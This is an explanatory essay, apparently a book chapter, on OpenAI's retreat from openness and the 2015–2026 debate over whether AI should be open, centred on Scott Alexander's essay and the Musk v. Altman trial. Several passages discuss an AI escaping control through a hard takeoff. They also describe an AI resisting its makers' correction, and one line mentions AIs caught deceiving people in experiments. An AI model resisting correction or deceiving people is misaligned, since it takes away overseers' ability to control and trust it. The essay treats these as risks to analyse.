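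The debate has since moved from whether to study the danger to whether to ban the technology. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Hinton and Bengio. The institute's next declaration, in March 2026, gave more space to concentration of power, warning that companies were replacing people and putting power in unaccountable institutions.

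People still argue that dangerous AI is too far off to worry about, but the timescale they suggest is shorter. In October 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), published in The Conversation, gave the verdicts of five experts. One of them, the ethicist Simon Coghlan, answered no because there was little evidence of a devastating superintelligence "coming any time soon". Ten years earlier, Ng had talked about hundreds or thousands of years.

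## OpenAI's promise of openness and what became of it

In October 2014 Musk was calling for regulators to oversee AI. On 11 December 2015 he helped launch OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that planned to build AI, with himself and Sam Altman, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, as co-chairs. Fortune (2015) reported that donors including Musk, Altman and the investor Peter Thiel had put up $1 billion, that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years, and that it would make its advances public. OpenAI would also share any patents with the world, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*.

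Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk later said he had envisioned OpenAI as an open source nonprofit that would act as a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023). By his account, he and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both tried to recruit Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher. Sutskever went back and forth before he agreed to direct OpenAI's research (Fortune, 2023).

Emails released years later in a lawsuit show that in May 2015 Altman told Musk it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he sent a fuller plan, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the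 world, and five people would decide how to do that when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. They would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk agreed to all of this, The Decoder notes, so six months before the launch the founders already expected to keep some work back.

The public announcement was also more careful than people remember. Brockman and Sutskever (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The Future of Life Institute posted that text on launch day. In the copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015), the sentence ends "as possible", without "safely". "Safely" is the word that would best support OpenAI's later claim that it never promised to release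 everything.

### The answer to Dr. Evil

On launch day Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy, who published the interview in the online magazine Backchannel. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected it to, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of only by, say, Google. Levy then asked whether open access would also empower Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. Musk called it an excellent question and said they had debated it quite a bit.

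Altman answered that people already protect themselves against Dr. Evil because "most humans are good" and can together contain the bad ones, a reply the electronics magazine Elektor also quoted. He thought many AIs would do the same. The situation would be really bad, he said, if a single AI were a billion times more powerful than anything else and it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk described the choice as between many AIs and a small number. In the part of the interview reprinted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, he said "probably many is good", and that each AI should be an extension of its user rather than a separate central intelligence.

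The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very capable AI whatever OpenAI does. This rules out relinquishment but doesn't address any of the three fears by itself.
2. The worst case is one AI vastly stronger than all the others. This covers all three fears, because its owner could dominate everyone, a criminal could take it over, or it could escape control with nothing able to stop it.
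3. If OpenAI gives its work to everyone, many people will have AIs of similar strength. This addresses concentration of power.
4. Most people are good, and each person's AI will do what that person wants. This addresses misuse. It assumes that someone has solved the control problem.
5. The AIs of the good majority can contain the AIs of the few bad actors. This addresses misuse, and also loss of control if only an occasional AI goes wrong.

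The conclusion is that the safest course is to give AI to as many people as possible.

Altman gave Levy two further reasons. He said that keeping a technology secret had seldom made anyone safer, and that if only one party could have AI, nobody could say whether it should be Google, the American government, the Chinese government or someone worse. He also admitted that he was still uncertain after hours of debate with Musk.

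His doubt was reasonable because the plan, like Hibbard's, didn't give people the computers to run the published designs. Altman also told Levy that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result, so Google could add its own unpublished research and stay ahead.

A well-meaning majority may not be enough either. Suppose 100 million people have a powerful AI and one in 100,000 of them wants to cause mass death. If everyone else's AIs stop 99.9% of the attacks by those 1,000 people, one still succeeds. A society can live with one successful fraud or burglary, but not with one engineered plague. Dr. Evil's neighbours can contain him today partly because he is about as strong as each of them and can do only limited damage before they arrive.

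The plan does least to prevent loss of control. A thousand AIs can correct one that misbehaves if the rest behave, but if they all run on the same published code, they may share a hidden flaw and go wrong in the same way. Elektor interpreted the interview to mean that an AI that develops as part of people will be just as good and just as bad for humanity as people are for each other, but that holds only if the AI follows its owner's wishes.

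Most of the early coverage did not discuss this, and instead listed the donors and famous researchers in an admiring tone. In *Inside OpenAI*, an interview for SingularityHUB, Fan (2015) wrote that the billion dollars let the laboratory stand on "sky-high moral grounds" because it did not need financial gain. Afflictor was an exception, and found it interesting that a man who feared superintelligence wanted as many people as possible to have it. It answered his case for safety in numbers with "Perhaps", since some of those people would have bad intentions and powerful tools. A week after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published a much longer objection, which soon reached OpenAI's founders.

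### What the founders wrote in private

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. He linked to Alexander's essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, for the more obvious points. Hassabis had his own reasons to discourage OpenAI, since it was supposed to counterbalance the laboratory he ran, but Alexander, whose argument he relied on, had no stake in either.

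Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, whose reply became widely quoted. When OpenAI first published the exchange in 2024, it included the link to Alexander's essay but removed the original sender's name. The version from the court record, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), shows that Hassabis sent it.

Sutskever began by summarizing Alexander's argument that an unsafe AI may be easier to build than a safe one. If so, a laboratory that publishes all its work helps any unscrupulous group with enough computers to build an unsafe AI, which could then go through a hard takeoff. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "open" in OpenAI, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added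 in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk copied in Altman and Brockman and replied "Yup" about five minutes later, according to the email timestamps.

How much Musk agreed to is debatable, because Sutskever's message contained several claims and a one-word reply within five minutes is weak evidence of a considered policy. But the published emails show no objection from Musk or the others to the plain statement that OpenAI would become less open later. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. In the same interview, Altman had wondered how much Google would share as its systems approached human intelligence.

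Sutskever's definition of "open" also removes the defense against Dr. Evil in OpenAI's public plan, which relied on many people having their own AIs to keep the bad ones in check. People who receive only the benefits of AI, such as new medicines or cheaper services, have no AI to defend themselves with and depend on whoever has it to be good and stay good. The new definition does much more than the old one to prevent misuse, but it brings back the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders had set out to avoid, with OpenAI in the position they had feared Google would occupy.

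The remark about recruitment fits what the others were writing. A few days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In 2015 OpenAI could not match what Google and Facebook paid, but openness appealed to researchers, who like to publish because their reputations depend on it. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, told *Wired* in 2016 that large companies had offered him two or three times his market value and that the offers had put him off. The founders may still have been sincere about spreading AI, but openness also had a practical use for OpenAI that would end once the laboratory could attract people in other ways.

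### The charter and GPT-2

At first OpenAI was as open as it had promised. It regularly published papers and code, and in 2016 it released Gym, a free set of practice environments for training AI, which became widely used by researchers.

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a charter that made Sutskever's forecast official. The company committed to "publishing most of our AI research" for the time being, but said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, when it would share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. The charter doesn't mention open source. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harmed humanity or unduly concentrated power. It also promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help the rival, to avoid a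 race that left no time for safety work.

The first test came ten months later, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word from about eight million web pages and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI released only a version with 124 million and withheld the training data and code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right, but it thought researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish and wanted to start the discussion early.

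OpenAI then released the model in stages, leaving time between releases to watch for misuse and let outside partners study it. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written. The detector would catch 9,500 of those 10,000, but if it also wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts, it would add 49,500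 false alarms, and about five out of six flagged posts would come from people.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This could support either side of the argument over the delayed release. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to criminals, who could already hire people to write lies cheaply.

Many AI researchers were scornful from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, said that OpenAI was doing the opposite of what its name promised, spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing the work. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in the online magazine The Gradient that OpenAI should release the model, comparing it to Photoshop, which he said had done limited harm because everyone learned that pictures can be faked. Others suspected a publicity stunt,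 since newspapers around the world had reported on an AI "too dangerous to release".

The critics were right that one laboratory can't hold a method back for long by itself. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution had delayed public access to such a model by roughly six months. But the critics said little about what a laboratory should do with a model that really was dangerous, which was the case OpenAI said it was practicing for.

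### From publishing to selling

A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. Investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI described the model's design in a paper but did not release the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) and paid according to how much text the model processed. In the announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the model. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was so large that few people outside big companies could run it, so a paid service would reach more people. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the service, but could not take back a published model.

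The last two arguments are good, though the one about size weakened within a few years. In 2022 an international group of volunteers released BLOOM, an open-weight model slightly larger than GPT-3, and in later years people learned to get better results from models small enough to run on a single computer. OpenAI had made the same argument about misuse with GPT-2, but this time it listed money first. In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, and Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

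When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped sharing much of the science too. Its technical report gave test results and discussed safety, but left out the model's size, its training data and how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change. He also said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier policy, because once AI became extremely powerful it would make no sense to open-source it.

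This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, in which he treated openness as a sensible first stage that OpenAI would later abandon on purpose. If OpenAI was following that plan, he had no mistake to admit. Sutskever may have forgotten the email, or he may have come to think that even the early openness had done harm by teaching competitors. He may also have been talking about the public promise, which was more generous than the private one.

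OpenAI continued to release some of its work, including the weights of its speech transcription model Whisper in 2022, but it released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and August 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. Altman then wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed and the issue wasn't its highest priority.

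On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after testing how dangerous the larger one could become if someone retrained it for harm. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each word or part of a word, so it can run on a single powerful graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell both models, but OpenAI did not release the training data. It said the larger model performed about as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, one of its cheaper paid models. Two days later it launched the more capable GPT-5 and kept it closed, although Altman had promised in 2015 that everyone would get whatever OpenAI developed.

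### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in February 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI as open source. OpenAI (2024) responded with a blog post that quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The post's main text ends the quotation from Sutskever just before the words about recruitment, though OpenAI printed the whole email further down. Musk dropped the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

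By the time the trial began in Oakland, the dispute was mostly about money rather than openness. The jury heard opening statements on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026). Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit he had helped fund into a business. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring that had made the for-profit arm a public benefit corporation. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun" document, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed.

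On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day. The first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit had run out. Because the jurors found that it had, they had to skip the remaining questions and never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

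Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. According to The American Bazaar, the date of his federal suit meant that any harm had to date from after 5 August 2021 for the first claim and 5 August 2022 for the second. Musk said he had understood what was happening only in 2023, but OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. Before August 2021, it had publicly set up the for-profit arm, sold access to GPT-3 and licensed the technology to Microsoft, and Musk had complained about the licence on Twitter at the time. Because OpenAI had abandoned its early form so openly, it was harder for him to say that he hadn't noticed. The judge thought there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot.

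After the verdict, both sides claimed things the jury had not found. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* quotes Musk as saying that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. It also quotes OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, as saying the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk does own a competitor, xAI. It released the weights of its first Grok model about two weeks after he first sued, but kept its next one closed.

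Musk promised to appeal, but he first needed a final judgment. Other parts of the case are still open, so on 19 May he asked the judge to enter judgment separately on the claims she had decided. As of August 2026 she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an article by lawyers following the case. (The appeal xAI announced in July is in a separate suit over trade secrets.) The open parts are mainly Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that in July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to seek a settlement. The judge in the case had already expressed doubts about the competition claims, because she saw "fierce competition" in AI.

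### Safety, cost or profit?

The court did not settle why OpenAI became less open, but the emails and OpenAI's own announcements provide considerable evidence. The emails should be read with care, because one side in a lawsuit chose to publish many of them and nobody outside has seen everything the founders wrote.

Safety is the earliest documented reason for OpenAI's retreat from openness. Sutskever predicted the retreat on safety grounds in January 2016, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, and OpenAI gave the same reason in its charter two years later. The decision to hold back GPT-2 also fits this explanation, because the model was cheap enough for two students to copy and OpenAI had no product that a release would have undercut. But the managers who held it back were about to open a for-profit arm, so commercial motives can't be ruled out even there. The safety explanation is weaker for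 GPT-4, since Sutskever himself ranked safety behind competition.

OpenAI usually emphasizes cost. It says that in early 2017, work on a program that played the video game Dota showed that AGI would need far more computing power than the founders had imagined. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI published, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. The nonprofit had announced $1 billion but raised only about $135 million in all, less than $45 million of it from Musk. Musk accepted that the structure had to change. On a September 2017 call, according to notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, he looked for a way to turn the nonprofit into a company that was still essentially philanthropic, and said they must "not lose moral high ground". By December 2018 he was telling OpenAI that it needed billions a year immediately "or forget it".

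A shortage of money explains why OpenAI took investors, but it doesn't fully explain why OpenAI stopped publishing. Meta has spent billions of dollars on models and given the weights away, which it could afford because it makes its money from advertising. OpenAI had no other business and chose to cover its costs by selling the models themselves, which gave it a reason to keep them closed, since customers have less reason to pay for something that rivals can offer from a free copy. The dates also count against cost as the original reason, because Sutskever wrote his email about a year before OpenAI discovered that AGI would be so expensive.

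Commercial interest best explains when and how far OpenAI retreated from openness. OpenAI gave revenue as its first reason for keeping GPT-3 closed, Sutskever gave competition as his first reason for withholding details of GPT-4, and Altman reconsidered only after a competitor had won admirers by giving its model away. The documents can't show whether the people in charge wanted the money for the mission or for themselves, because either motive would have led to the same decisions. Most likely, the founders always meant to become less open at some point for the sake of safety, and the need to earn money made them do it earlier and more completely than the danger of their models at the time required.

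The founders still feared a single dominant AI, but they also began to fear that one of them would control it. In a February 2016 email, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of the planned company, Sutskever told him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Musk would keep absolute control even if he did not intend to at the time. Musk left less than six months later, according to Futurism. Sutskever's objection would also apply to anyone else who ran a closed OpenAI, including Altman, whom Sutskever and other directors briefly removed in November 2023.

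OpenAI became a counterweight to Google by competing with it rather than by giving its technology away. Several companies now build models of similar strength, so the single AI that Altman and Musk feared in 2015 has not appeared. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's models, but they do so on servers where the company sets the rules and can close accounts. Since 2019 it has not released the weights of its most capable language model, so we can't learn from its history whether good people's AIs would have contained Dr. Evil's.

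## Scott Alexander's objection and his later revision

OpenAI's founders had worried about who would use a powerful AI. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, asked whether anybody would be able to use one. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) concluded that publishing advanced AI could let the least careful developer destroy humanity. He had never done AI research, but Hassabis sent the essay to Musk, and Sutskever summarized it for the other founders. In August 2026, Alexander said he was neutral about open-weight models.

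### The home-made bomb

The essay opens with a story set in 1920, in which a group of rich and learned people worry that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They hire physicists, who find that the bomb needs uranium and that a single country could control the supply. The physicists then discover another bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from Ford Model T engine parts. If the builder makes any mistake, it explodes on the workbench and destroys half the planet. The group mails the instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week explosions have destroyed both hemispheres.

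Nobody in the story is evil, and the households destroy the world by making mistakes. The danger is therefore loss of control rather than misuse, and having a majority of good people doesn't protect against it. But the bomb in the story is imaginary, and Alexander still had to show that AI would also be easy to copy, hard to build safely and fatal when it fails.

Alexander began with Dr. Evil, the villain Levy had asked about. If Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, he wrote, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have solved the control problem. He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would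 be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, whose team could then spend its lead on safety. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, the lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

The argument depends on two conditions, a hard takeoff and an unsolved control problem. Alexander had several reasons to expect a hard takeoff. It took 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Human brains also face limits that computers don't, such as having to fit through the birth canal. Once engineers had an AI about as intelligent as a cow, he thought, they might reach human level by changing the number of simulated neurons in one line of code, and superintelligence by adding another zero to that number.

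The guess about the extra zero was partly right, since developers made much of their progress by making networks larger. But each zero required far more computing power, which takes money and time to buy, so a jump within a month looks less likely. Size also isn't the only factor in intelligence, as one reader pointed out in the comments under *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with the example of blue whales, which have large brains but no space programme.

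On the second condition, Alexander pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff, even after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can fix such errors, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction, just as we would fight aliens who claimed to have created us and wanted to correct our genes so that we ate our children.

A reader called Daniel replied that researchers could test for this in advance. If a program as intelligent as a rat turned out to have much worse bugs than one as intelligent as a flatworm, an open laboratory could publish the result as a warning to everyone. Alexander answered that evolution got animals to reproduce by giving them an urge to have sex, which worked until humans became intelligent enough to invent contraception, and nobody could have discovered that flaw by studying rats. Another reader feared that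 fixing the bugs in simple AIs would only make people overconfident. Daniel was right that early systems can give some warning, since researchers have already caught AIs deceiving people in staged experiments. But Alexander's example shows why passing such tests would prove little.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan would make sense if takeoff was slow and AI was easy to control, because many people would then have AIs of similar strength. If takeoff was fast but control was easy, he still thought openness was a mistake, because a villain like Dr. Evil could control the AI he downloaded. He said little about a slow takeoff with control unsolved, which is the closest of these cases to what has happened since.

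Alexander also seems to have softened the essay after publishing it. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, he writes that AI will become superhuman "very quickly, very dangerously". In the version now on his blog, he only asks what would follow if it did. A commenter on the blog quotes a phrase that now appears only in the institute's copy, so that copy is probably the original.

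### The most careless developer

Alexander described the risk of openness as "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". This risk exists even if most developers are careful. If each of n groups with a working design independently waits for the safety work with probability p, the probability that they all wait is pⁿ.

| Probability that each group waits | All of 3 wait | All of 50 wait | All of 1,000 wait |
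|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.08 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.61 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

If there are three groups and each has a 95% chance of waiting, the situation is reasonably safe. With 50 such groups, at least one will almost certainly go ahead. For 50 groups to be as safe as three, each would need about a 99.7% chance of waiting.

Real groups watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. They may all wait because they obey the same law or have seen the same frightening accident. If they always made the same choice, all 50 would wait with probability 0.95, the same as a single group. But a group that expects a rival to go ahead has less reason to wait, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is to expect this. If that lowered each group's probability of waiting from 0.95 to 0.90, the chance that all 50 would wait would fall from 8%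 to about 0.5%.

The calculation also counts only groups that can run the design. If 1,000 people download it but only three have enough computers, n is three. It applies only if one careless launch is enough to cause a disaster, which depends on Alexander's two conditions. If they don't hold, the remaining groups might notice the failure and deal with it.

### What he dismissed too quickly

Alexander then asked what OpenAI's founders were so afraid of, and answered the possible worries about concentrated AI in turn. One company's AI might become necessary to everyone, but people had said that of Microsoft Windows before Apple and Google overtook Microsoft. The rich might have better AIs, but that was trivial compared with extinction. If a company became too powerful, the government could break it up. A company could defeat the government only if its AI grew too fast for anyone to respond,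 and in such a hard takeoff OpenAI's plan would fail anyway.

The last of these is a good argument against the idea that spreading AI would stop a sudden takeover. But it applies only to a company that fights the government. A company could also gain power slowly with the government's help, or the government itself could control the AI. In either case, nobody strong enough to intervene would want to.

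Alexander trusted monopoly law too much. A judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. The United States sued Google over its search business in 2020. A judge found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, but in 2025 he declined to break it up. By then the case had lasted longer than the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But Alexander was right that rivals might prevent a monopoly without help from the courts, and so far several companies compete at the frontier.

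Alexander was most careless about the worst case. He wrote that if Google secretly built an AI strong enough to take over the world, its co-founder Larry Page might be no worse a ruler than some of the current ones. But current rulers die, and people sometimes overthrow them. A ruler with a superintelligence might make his regime permanent, and Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes that as well as extinction. Alexander mostly compared the destruction of humanity with a world in which rich people own nicer things. Extinction could still be more likely than a permanent dictatorship, or worse, but he didn't argue for either claim.

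Alexander ended this part of the essay with the history of real nuclear weapons. For four years the United States was the only country that had them, and after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki it mostly failed to exploit its advantage. Many countries have them now, and things are, in his words, "pretty okay". He argued that a brief monopoly is therefore tolerable, and that AI should not be open source, just as nuclear weapons should not be. Nine days later another blogger made the same comparison in *will openai inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), asking whether people would be safe if everyone could build a nuclear bomb as long as the good outnumbered the bad.

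Both were right that a majority of good people can't undo a nuclear explosion. But the history also gives some support to OpenAI's founders, because after 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb and were afraid to use it. Luck also played a part. Readers of Alexander's essay brought up the Cuban missile crisis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The comparison also leaves out materials. Ordinary bombs need uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but the bomb in Alexander's story needed neither. Whether AI resembled the ordinary bomb or the one made from car parts depended on how much computing power it would take, which the essay hardly discussed.

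### The replies

The essay drew nearly 800 comments. In one of the best, a reader called Ruben pointed out that a published program for breaking strong encryption is no use to a teenager without a supercomputer. The first superhuman AIs might likewise stay with the few who could afford the hardware and electricity. Another reader objected that a single running copy would be enough to doom everyone. That is true, but it still matters a great deal whether three groups or 50 can run it.

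An academic AI researcher who knew many people at OpenAI thought Alexander had misunderstood what the laboratory would do. The researcher said it would teach programs to recognize cats, translate languages and play Atari games, and would publish the results, as other laboratories already did. This was a fair description of OpenAI's first years. But Altman had told Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, so Alexander was answering a claim the founders had made.

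A reader called Chris suggested a compromise in which OpenAI would publish for now and stop if a hard takeoff began to look likely. Sutskever proposed something similar in his email two weeks later. Another reader agreed in principle but doubted that people would stop in time, and a hard takeoff might give no warning. James Babcock noticed that the word "safely" had disappeared from OpenAI's launch statement about two days after its publication. Alexander's essay quotes the later wording.

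Hibbard published a reply in March 2016 to defend a petition for transparency in AI that he, Goertzel and others had supported. He argued against a hard takeoff, saying that the first human-level AI would already use its computers fairly efficiently, so its makers could not speed it up much by improving efficiency. It would also still have to learn by interacting with the world, as he had argued in 2008. He also answered the example of the line of code with the extra zero. In mammals, larger brains have more connections per neuron, which keeps every part of the network within a few steps of every other. If AI works the same way, adding neurons becomes harder as the number grows.

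Hibbard also thought that even a slow takeoff would produce a few dominant AIs rather than many equal ones, because intelligence could be used to earn money, which would buy more intelligence. He therefore worried more than Alexander did about concentration of power. He most feared that companies would use AI to persuade people through ordinary conversation without their noticing. Alexander had written that the government could pass a complicated regulation against anyone who used AI to exploit others. Hibbard replied that companies most easily gain influence over their regulators when the subject is complicated. He also asked how anyone would know whether Dr. Good's intentions were good.

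Hibbard's remedy was public anger at secret projects, like the anger drivers felt when they learned that Volkswagen's software had cheated on emissions tests. The example partly works against him, because researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust emissions on the road, without access to the code. Outside testing can therefore reveal a deception even when the design stays secret. Hibbard also relied on governments to find and stop a secret Dr. Amoral, who would need many computers. That would work better against someone training a frontier model than against someone misusing a finished one.

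Goertzel's blog post *Transparent AGI* (2016) drew on Hibbard's reply. He granted that once a particular AGI exists, it might be safer with a small group of good people. But he argued that the choice between open and closed development also affects what kind of AGI people build. A diverse community with no product to sell might notice risks that a company overlooks. Openness would make it easier for a malicious group to obtain an AGI, but would make accidents by well-meaning or merely commercial groups less likely. He thought the second effect could outweigh the first, though he admitted that he had no conclusive argument.

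Goertzel also said that Alexander would have a reasonable case for secrecy if AGI depended on one simple trick and the people who knew it deserved trust. But if AGI takes years of work on many parts, he argued, employees will change jobs and the secrets will get out anyway. So far the second picture has been more accurate, because competitors have matched one another's advances without being given the details. Goertzel also hoped that an open project might overtake the companies, as Linux had in some areas, but this has not happened for the most capable models.

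In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed really bad, and that developers should decide separately about each kind of information. She considered papers and data fairly safe to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them, but thought publishing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe. She suggested publishing the code that states the system's goal, so that the public could check it, and withholding the code that pursues it. In today's models, though, the stated goal of training doesn't reliably show what the system has learned to do.

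### "OpenAI makes humanity less safe"

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which recommended Alexander's essay, objected to the laboratory's existence as well as its openness. It argued that if OpenAI's research could lead to superintelligence, the laboratory had started a race with DeepMind, which would otherwise have had a comfortable lead and time to check its work. Each side would trust itself more than its rival and cut corners to finish first. Publishing the results would bring in more competitors. If the research could not lead to superintelligence, OpenAI was taking money and talent from people working on the control problem. The grant was larger than the foundation's recent grants to four other AI safety organizations combined.

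Some readers defended openness with the familiar case for outside review. They also argued that a laboratory that worked in public would give rivals less reason to suspect it of planning to dominate them, and that if a race was coming anyway, it was better for every competitor to have the best safety methods. One critic replied that the worst wars in history had involved several powers. Another compared OpenAI to a Jurassic Park that let people grow dinosaurs at home instead of being built safely.

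A commenter also raised the unilateralist's curse, which extends Alexander's argument to careful people. Suppose 50 well-meaning researchers each judge whether a result is safe to publish. All of them will make some error, and the one who most underestimates the danger will publish. The commenter advised anyone considering such a step to treat the fact that nobody else had taken it as evidence against it.

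The post's prediction of a race seems to have held up better than its account of how one would start. Competition did intensify, but OpenAI did the most to provoke it with ChatGPT, whose model it kept closed, which shows that a laboratory can speed up a race without giving its models away.

### What changed by 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open weights. Alexander responded the next month in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that some of the letter's supporters suspected that people worried about superintelligence were leading the opposition. He knew of no AI safety organization that made banning open weights its main focus, and he was neutral himself.

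Alexander explained that he and others had objected in 2015 before they knew how important computing power, training and scale were. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who obtained the algorithm could develop it further and become a leading laboratory. As it turned out, a person who downloads a model can use it but, in his view, can't improve on it, because training a better one takes enormous numbers of computers. Thousands of people may have a copy, but n in the earlier table is the small number of groups that can build a better model.

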